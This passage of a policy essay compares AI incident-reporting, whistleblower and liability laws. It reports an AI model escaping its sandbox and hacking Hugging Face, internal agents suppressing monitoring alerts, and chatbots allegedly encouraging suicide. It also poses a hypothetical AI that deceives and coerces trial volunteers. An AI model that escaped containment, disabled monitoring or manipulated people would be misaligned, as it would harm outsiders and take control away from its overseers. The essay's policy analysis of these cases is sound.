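Two laws can both require incident reporting and still cover almost entirely different events. The FRONTIER Act would cover the escapes and break-ins but neither of the harms to individuals. The EU act clearly covers the biased hiring tool and probably the suicide, but it is debatable whether it covers a model that escapes without injuring anyone. An AI ethics advocate who supported the FRONTIER Act for its incident reporting would get no reports of discrimination, and a catastrophic-risk advocate might miss the warnings she most wanted if she copied the EU definition.

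The state laws do worst on this test. Neither California's nor New York's clearly requires companies to report any of the four events, including the two closest to what the laws' sponsors were worried about.

### What companies have reported so far

Nobody outside the government knows how many reports California has received. The state has opened a confidential portal for developers and the public, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York has no filings yet because its law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

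An empty file could mean that companies are hiding incidents, that they have read the definition as narrowly as the state did, or that nothing serious enough has happened. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any of them did so outside a test by deceiving the company, the incident would be a stronger candidate for the deception category than the Hugging Face hack. Whether OpenAI filed a report is confidential.

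Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the next day it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no similar incidents. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterward, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

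The disclosures were useful, but the companies decided what to disclose. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the hack, but only over an 18-day period beginning in late June, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but complained that it included little about OpenAI's failures as an organization. Members of Congress asked for key records and got little. A mandatory report would not necessarily provide this information either, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

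OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the state's attorney general sued the company over the hack, alleging public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety. Two days later, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

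### Should near misses count?

SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents only after someone has been hurt. Its predecessor, the vetoed SB 1047, covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of its controls. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. That seems likely, although the company could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

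Catastrophic-risk advocates want incident reporting mainly for the near misses. A regulator that learns about loss of control only after it has killed someone learns too late, as the other airlines did in 1974. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Marta Ziosi of the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes the related argument that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It counts sorting that information among the state's important early decisions.

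AI agents often ignore instructions, usually with trivial results. If every such failure counted as a loss of control, the office would get more reports than it could sort through. The FRONTIER Act risks this by leaving "loss of control" undefined. A better rule might cover any model that escapes an environment meant to contain it, disables monitoring, or enters someone else's system without permission. These events are specific enough for an engineer to recognize within 72 hours.

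Near misses also occur with the harms that concern AI ethics advocates. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. A report would still have alerted other companies that were training software on their past hiring decisions. No American frontier AI law would require such a report today, and the EU's reporting duty would not cover a tool that never went into use.

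### Confidential reports and the people harmed

The American measures all keep incident reports confidential. This makes sense when a report explains how a model got past its safeguards, since publishing the details could help someone repeat the attack. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. But aviation shows that the government can protect the person who reports and still publish what happened.

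California's yearly summary will be anonymized and aggregated, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary may contain little useful information. If the state received only one report in a year, it probably couldn't describe the incident in enough detail to help other developers without identifying the company. Bias incidents rarely raise the same security problem, so rules written for escaped models would require needless secrecy if a legislature later extended them to discrimination.

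Both camps could support a duty to notify those affected by an incident, separate from any duty to inform the public. SB 53 has no equivalent of a data breach notice, so even a developer that reported a hack like the one at Hugging Face would not have to alert the victim under that law. Notification would help a hacked company fix the vulnerability and let a rejected applicant know that a faulty tool had scored her.

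Affected people can already file reports themselves in California, and the RAISE and FRONTIER Acts also provide for this. But the California right guarantees little. Under SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, the state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The filer also has to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, which Hugging Face could attempt. The family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot could also file, but the state could fairly answer that the death falls outside the definition.

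The EU act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the act's rules complain to a national authority, which covers more of the people AI ethics advocates want to help. But people need some idea of what happened before they can complain. For example, an applicant who gets a form rejection can't report a biased tool unless someone has told her that one was used.

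## What should employees be protected for disclosing?

Both camps want the law to protect employees who report AI hazards, because most private employers in the United States can fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Employees may know about hazards that outsiders can't see. An engineer who tests a scoring tool may find a bias that applicants never learn about, and when a model escapes its test environment, perhaps only a dozen employees see the logs. Existing whistleblower protections usually cover reports of lawbreaking, but many AI hazards are legal. For example, training a model that turns out to give good advice on culturing pathogens doesn't by itself break any federal law.

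*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. For decades government employees have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule. Private employees depend on state laws and on federal statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as the corporate fraud law Congress passed after Enron. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's also covers substantial and specific dangers.

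### How OpenAI kept former employees quiet

A company can use money to keep former employees silent. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than humans. The company asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticizing it. According to his statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he stood to lose his vested equity (a stake he had already earned as pay) within 60 days if he refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the stake at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he didn't sign.

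The terms also made it hard for employees to discuss the agreement with each other. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post that quotes Vox's reporting, says that even acknowledging the agreement would have violated it. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

After Vox published the story in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The company released most former employees from the clause, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported, and promised not to cancel their equity. Quartz noted an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Kokotajlo therefore risked the money but apparently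 didn't lose it. The threat could still pressure others, because a person with a week to decide couldn't know that OpenAI had never carried it out.

### Gebru's departure and the California law

AI ethics advocates had their own case more than three years earlier. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and offered to arrange a departure date if Google couldn't meet them. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. The company said the paper didn't meet its publication standards, and it objected to an email in which she had criticized its record on diversity. Google fired Mitchell two months later and accused her of moving confidential documents out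 of the company.

Everything Gebru's paper criticized was legal, so she was not reporting a crime. Whistleblower laws also mostly protect reports to a manager or the government, but she wanted to publish research. In March 2021, a group of Google workers asked legislators for stronger protection for AI researchers who criticize harmful technology.

California did pass a law against silencing agreements that year, though it came out of a dispute at another company. Ifeoma Ozoma left Pinterest in 2020 and, despite a nondisclosure agreement, accused it of race and sex discrimination. She campaigned for the Silenced No More Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2021. The act stops employers from using settlements and exit agreements to hide harassment or discrimination at work. An exit agreement that limits what a former employee may say about the workplace must also state that she can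 still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful.

The act helped people who had suffered discrimination, but like the older laws, it protected only disclosures about unlawful conduct. It had been in force for more than two years when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, gave Kokotajlo his exit papers. The exception it required would have let him describe unlawful conduct, but he wanted to say that OpenAI was being reckless with technology it was legally free to build.

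### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies made their own demands. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Freedom to criticize: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no punishing critics through the equity they have earned.
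- An anonymous channel: a way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
- Open discussion: freedom to raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- No retaliation for going public: protection for people who reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

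The signers accepted that employees should try a proper anonymous channel first, but wanted them to remain free to go straight to the public until their company had one.

The letter's signatories described risks ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction, so the four principles would cover an engineer worried about bias as well as one worried about loss of control. But the three scientists who endorsed the letter, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, were all on the catastrophic-risk side, and no prominent AI ethics advocate joined them. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, said he had no particular complaint about any employer and had signed partly to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

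### Three legal tests

The letter asked companies for voluntary promises. Legislators have since proposed three rules for deciding which reports the law should protect.

The narrowest option is to protect only reports of violations of law. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have protected people who report "AI violations", which DLA Piper says it defined as violations of federal law or regulations related to developing, deploying or operating AI. This narrow definition is surprising because the Senate version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects some reports about dangers that are legal. The draft's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also introduced the U.S. House version of that bill, and the draft incorporated it.

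A test based on lawbreaking protects more disclosures when there are more laws to break. The draft would have required developers to report critical safety incidents, so the test would have protected an employee who exposed a company for hiding one. The EU AI Act has much broader requirements and extends Europe's whistleblower rules to breaches of them, so a similar test protects many more disclosures there.

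California's SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the whistleblower clause covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

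The third test is substantial and specific danger. Three Republican and three Democratic senators put it in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which they introduced in May 2025. Their bill protects reports of three things:

- violations of federal law connected with AI;
- security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system;
- any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security.

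The bill applies to almost any business with paid workers, so it would cover hospitals and vendors of hiring software. A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

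Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before a danger counts as substantial and specific. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that thin patrols were making parks and a busy parkway less safe. A federal appeals court sided with her in 2010. Judges in such cases consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be.

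### Two engineers

Suppose an engineer works for a company whose software ranks hospital patients for extra care. She finds that it gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, a flaw that researchers documented in 2019 in a widely used American program. Her manager tells her to leave the fix for next year's version.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, her protection would depend on civil rights law. Federal law forbids racial discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, but it applies mainly to hospitals and insurers, and lawyers could argue over whether an unintended disparity violates it. She would need only a reasonable belief that the disparity was illegal, but she would still be wise to see a lawyer first, and many people in her position would keep quiet.

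SB 53 would not help her. Her employer doesn't train frontier models, and patients miss out on care one at a time, so there is no single incident with more than 50 victims. The Senate bill probably would help her, because untreated illness is a danger to public health, she can name the product and the patients affected, and the company has declined to fix it. If the software ranked job applicants instead, nobody's health would be at stake, and she would have to show that she reasonably believed the company was breaking employment discrimination law.

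Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer discovers that a model broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. His manager records a configuration error and runs the next test with the same settings. The escape itself probably violates no federal law. Even if the model broke into another company's computers, hacking statutes generally require intent, and his employer would say it never intended the break-in. Under the draft act, he would be better protected for reporting that the company had failed to file an incident report, if one was required.

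He has a reasonable argument for protection under SB 53. The whistleblower clause covers a risk of catastrophe, whereas the duty to report incidents mostly begins once someone is hurt. The law could therefore protect him for revealing an escape that his employer had no duty to report. But he would have to believe that the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold, and his job would have to involve safety. A network engineer who noticed the strange traffic might not qualify.

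| | Great American AI Act (draft) | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report must concern | A violation of federal law related to AI | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
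| Biased medical model | Perhaps, if civil rights law applies | No | Probably |
| Model escapes its test environment | Only if the company broke a federal rule | Perhaps, if the engineer works on safety and sees a catastrophic risk | Probably, because the company carried on as before |

The Senate bill is the only one of the three that would probably protect both engineers, so it is the best candidate for a whistleblower law that both camps could support. Read literally, however, it protects reports of a company's *failure to respond* to a danger, so a company could fire the first person to report a danger and argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Protecting reports of the danger itself would fix this.

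The test would also give little protection to the best-known dissenter in either camp. Kokotajlo feared what OpenAI would do with systems it had not yet built, and a court that asks how soon the harm could happen might call that speculative. Gebru's paper was about large language models in general. The test is much better suited to an engineer who has found a defect than to a researcher who thinks the whole company is heading in the wrong direction.

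None of this is federal law yet. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

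In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons tried another route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. But it was competing with many other amendments. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 alone lists dozens, all "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators can call them up later but may never do so. In October the Center for American Progress was still proposing additions to the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

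### Contractors and data workers

People who are not employees of the developer do much of the work that reveals problems in AI systems. They include outside red teamers and workers who label training data or rate a model's answers. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected some of them, but late amendments removed contractors.

The Senate bill covers current and former independent contractors. A freelance red teamer could therefore tell a member of Congress that a developer was ignoring her findings, and the developer could not legally end her contract for it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defense amendment with adding contractors, but the 2025 text already covered them.

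Data workers are harder to protect because an outsourcing firm usually stands between them and the AI company. Suppose a labeler in Texas notices that her team is marking dangerous medical advice as safe. Under the bill, the outsourcing firm counts as her employer because it pays her, so it could not fire her for telling a regulator. But the bill protects internal reports only if they go to someone who works for her employer. If she emailed the AI company, which ordered the labels and could correct them fastest, she would have no clear protection.

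Many data workers also live outside the United States. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm. American employment laws normally don't apply abroad unless Congress specifies that they do, and the bill has no such provision. Low pay or traumatic work also wouldn't count as an "AI violation" under the bill unless the conditions broke federal law. Europe's whistleblower directive goes further by covering people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

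AI ethics advocates have long complained about the treatment of these workers, so they have an obvious reason to want the law to cover them. Catastrophic-risk advocates should want this too, because a worker paid to test whether a model will explain how to make nerve agents may be the first to find out that it has started to do so. Neither camp would have to give up anything it cares about to support this coverage.

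### The campaign for published policies

Most people who report a problem try their own company first, as did about three-quarters of those who have received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. A company's internal procedures therefore matter a good deal, but in mid-2025 outsiders could rarely read them.

On July 30, 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign to change this. In *AI Companies*, the launch announcement, AIWI asks each company to publish its full whistleblowing policy, including whom it protects, how it investigates and how an employee can report outside the company. AIWI would also like companies to regularly publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies. OpenAI had, but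 only after the outcry over its exit agreements. AIWI also said that many AI employees didn't know, understand or trust their companies' existing reporting channels.

More than 30 organizations and experts supported the campaign. The AI groups among them, such as the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Secure AI Project and SaferAI, mostly work on catastrophic risk or general AI policy. Other supporters included whistleblower and anti-corruption organizations, such as the Government Accountability Project, the National Whistleblower Center and Transparency International. These organizations help people report fraud, discrimination and unsafe products in every industry, so their interests overlap with those of AI ethics advocates. But AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and EPIC were not on the list. The supporters were therefore more an alliance between AI safety groups and whistleblower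 specialists than one between the two AI camps.

SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but not to publish how well it works. Employees can use published policies to compare companies before they take a job, but they can't tell from a policy whether managers will follow it.

### The objection about leaked secrets

Some people who worry about AI risk thought the Right to Warn letter went too far. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that professions that manage risk usually develop some form of whistleblower protection. But he argued that leaking confidential information from a frontier lab could be "outright dangerous", and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged fit. He also thought the letter would damage an informal bargain in which AI companies let employees publicly voice worries about catastrophe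 as long as they kept the companies' secrets.

Achiam was right that some evidence, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen, is too dangerous to publish. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signers, usefully distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would let someone else copy it. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. If a company skips a test it promised to run, that fact is confidential, but revealing it wouldn't help competitors or terrorists.

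The American laws and bills deal with most of the remaining danger by limiting who can receive a protected report. SB 53 and the Senate bill protect disclosures to the government and within the company, but not to the press. This is a fair answer to Achiam, but it gives up part of the letter's proposal, since an employee would have no other protected way to report her concern if the company and the government both ignored her.

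Trade secret law leaves another gap. Since 2016, federal law has let people give trade secrets to a government official in confidence without being sued, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who handed over technical evidence of a danger that breaks no law could not rely on this. The Senate bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so an employer might argue that it doesn't protect that person either. Congress could add a sentence or two extending the trade secret rule to substantial and specific dangers. The official would still have to keep the evidence confidential.

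Secrecy rules can also give a company a pretext for firing a critic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he wrote a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI later accused him of leaking a planning document to outside researchers, although he had removed the confidential parts. He also says the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI may have seen things differently.

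The Senate bill would probably have covered the memo, because the memo concerned the theft of advanced AI. Under the bill's burden of proof, which comes from aviation law, Aschenbrenner would have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him even without the memo.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

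OpenAI gave a similar reason when it fired three members of its safety staff in the fall of 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside review. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter the three published a week later.

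OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

The former employees each told a different story:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
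- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

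They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject in September. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, since safety researchers can break rules like anyone else, and a company that wanted to remove critics would look for broken rules. The same uncertainty surrounds OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that a firing like hers was retaliation. A hearing with access to the company's records could at least test both accounts.

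Korbak might not get an honest answer even if the Senate bill were law, because it protects what people tell the government, Congress or their own company, but not what they tell METR. SB 53 has the same limitation. An auditor needs honest answers when asking employees whether they really follow the safety procedures, or when asking the makers of a hiring tool whether they left out unfavorable data. Legislators who require audits could protect what employees tell independent auditors in both cases.

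## Who should pay when AI causes harm?

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal an injury, but they don't compensate the injured person. Both camps think developers of unreasonably dangerous AI should pay, as Arnold and Toner observed. Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly want the threat of huge damages to make developers more careful, because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to sue or pay. AI ethics advocates want that too, but many of the people they speak for have already lost a job, a home or a child and need money and an explanation.

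### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wronged her, usually for money. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs factory ventilation. The agent switches off a fan to save electricity, and fumes injure a visitor. She might sue the developer under any of three doctrines.

| Doctrine | What the visitor must prove | Her main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused her injury | Finding the careless decision in the developer's records |
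| Product liability | The agent was a product with a defect when the developer sold it, and the defect caused her injury | Showing, in many states, that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The developer carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and its particular danger caused her injury | Persuading the court that building AI is that kind of activity |

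Lawyers often call product liability strict too, because a manufacturer can lose even if it took every care. But the visitor must prove a defect under product liability, while under the last doctrine she doesn't have to prove either a defect or carelessness. Similarly, someone hit by rubble from a dynamite blast can collect damages from a blaster who followed every precaution.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Courts usually ask narrow questions in negligence cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether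 the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI like dynamite, so that developers would pay for the harm it causes even if they had been careful.

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, thousands of companies can use it to protect themselves, but the developer collects only a small part of that benefit. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the damage when a criminal used the same model for an attack, so it might withhold the feature from everyone. Negligence also covers cases that product liability tends to miss because nobody has sold anything, such as the theft of a model or a company's internal use of it. The OpenAI model that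 hacked Hugging Face was being tested internally, so Hugging Face would probably find negligence the easier claim.

Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty of care not to release agents that do what the law would forbid a person to do. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, without further evidence from inside the company.

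### The chatbot cases

The best-known tests of these doctrines are lawsuits by families of people who died after talking to chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, and she sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

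In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The families avoided a trial, but no jury decided whether the app was defective. No appeals court reviewed the ruling either, so other judges don't have to follow it.

OpenAI faces a larger group of suits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and seven more plaintiffs filed on one day that November. In December the estate of a woman killed by her son sued, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Because she was a bystander to the product, her case is harder to fit into a doctrine based largely on what consumers expect.

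Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs in cases this extreme can usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But finding it costs money, and a family facing years of expense will accept a smaller settlement or not sue at all. Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The state also gave people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

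### Making near misses expensive

A lawsuit can make an AI developer pay for one death, but not for human extinction. The developer would run out of money long before the harm reached that scale. If its assets and insurance would cover 1,000 deaths, an accident that killed a million people would cost it no more than one that killed 1,000, so it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the worse one.

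In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, and the accident shows that something far worse could have happened, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of the worse event. In one of his examples, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay them ordinary compensation. It would also pay punitive damages because the system had deceived and coerced people against its makers' wishes, and a more capable system with the same tendency might wait for a chance to do much greater damage.

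The calculation has two steps. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion of expected harm

Suppose also that there is a 1-in-10 chance that the flaw behind this risk will cause a smaller accident that reaches court. That case should carry:

$1 billion ÷ 1/10 = $10 billion in extra damages

Before releasing the model, the developer then faces a 10% chance of paying $10 billion. That is an average cost of $1 billion, equal to the average harm to everyone else. If the release would earn less than this, the developer has a reason to wait or make the model safer.

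The extra damages grow quickly as near misses become rarer.

| Chance that a related accident reaches court | Extra damages in that case |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion |

In the bottom row, the near miss is as rare as the catastrophe, and the damages are just as impossible to pay. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could insure. With only ten, they probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks.

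Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The drug company could train its system never to lie to trial volunteers but leave its other deceptive behavior unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that courts should award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is sensible, but courts would have to make another difficult estimate.

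American law is a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages much greater than nine times the compensation. If the people injured in the drug trial won $20 million, an extra $10 billion would be 500 times their compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such damages, but a statute would still face the same constitutional objection.

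The proposal also reopens the camps' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, because the extra damages depend on the probability of catastrophe. If a juror put that probability at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would fall from $10 billion to $10 million. In a post published by LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, Weil argued that liability works well when people disagree about AI's dangers, since companies pay only for injuries that occur. This is true of ordinary compensation, though not of the extra damages, and it is a good reason for both camps to support liability.

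### What a rejected job applicant needs

Discrimination poses almost the reverse problem. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 women, who lose an average of $2,000 each in wages. The vendor may well be able to pay the total of $40 million. But no lawyer will spend years on a claim for $2,000, and most of the women don't know that software rejected them. A right to sue as a group would help them more than punitive damages based on the risk of a catastrophe, because nobody expects their case to foreshadow one.

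Job applicants who sue over screening software need evidence from two companies. The employer knows who applied and who got interviews, while the vendor knows how the tool calculated its scores, and each can blame the other. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that screening software used by many employers discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, the vendor, could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings help applicants because one suit against a vendor can cover decisions at hundreds of employers.

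Even workers who win may receive little money. For intentional sex discrimination, federal law caps compensatory and punitive damages together at $300,000 per worker, not counting lost pay. If the discrimination was unintentional, as it often is with software, these damages aren't available. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, which makes private lawsuits more important.

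AI ethics advocates therefore have reason to want liability for both developers and deployers (the companies that use AI systems), as well as group lawsuits and a right to see records. Catastrophic-risk advocates have less need for deployer liability, because a hospital or small business can do little about a dangerous ability that the developer built into a model.

### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

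The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the stricter one, which would make developers of frontier models pay for catastrophic harm even without proof of carelessness or a defect. The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It exempts deployers, universities and startups.

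Unlike the frontier laws, the bill lets victims add up harm over any 12-month period. If a chatbot caused more than 100 suicides in separate conversations within a year, the families could argue that the deaths were a catastrophe. But a single family might struggle to prove how many other deaths there were. Discrimination would not count, however many people it affected.

The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would help more people. It would classify frontier models as products and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for defective ones. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

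That record-keeping rule is close to what a rejected applicant needs, but the bill excludes models built for a single task, such as a program that only scores résumés. If an employer used a frontier model instead, the bill could apply, but state product liability law usually covers physical injury and property damage, not a lost job. Catastrophic-risk advocates would not have to give up anything to extend the record-keeping duty to hiring software.

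### From SB 1047 to the AI LEAD Act

SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier AI bill, would not have given injured people a new right to sue. Its final version would have let the state attorney general seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, mainly when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

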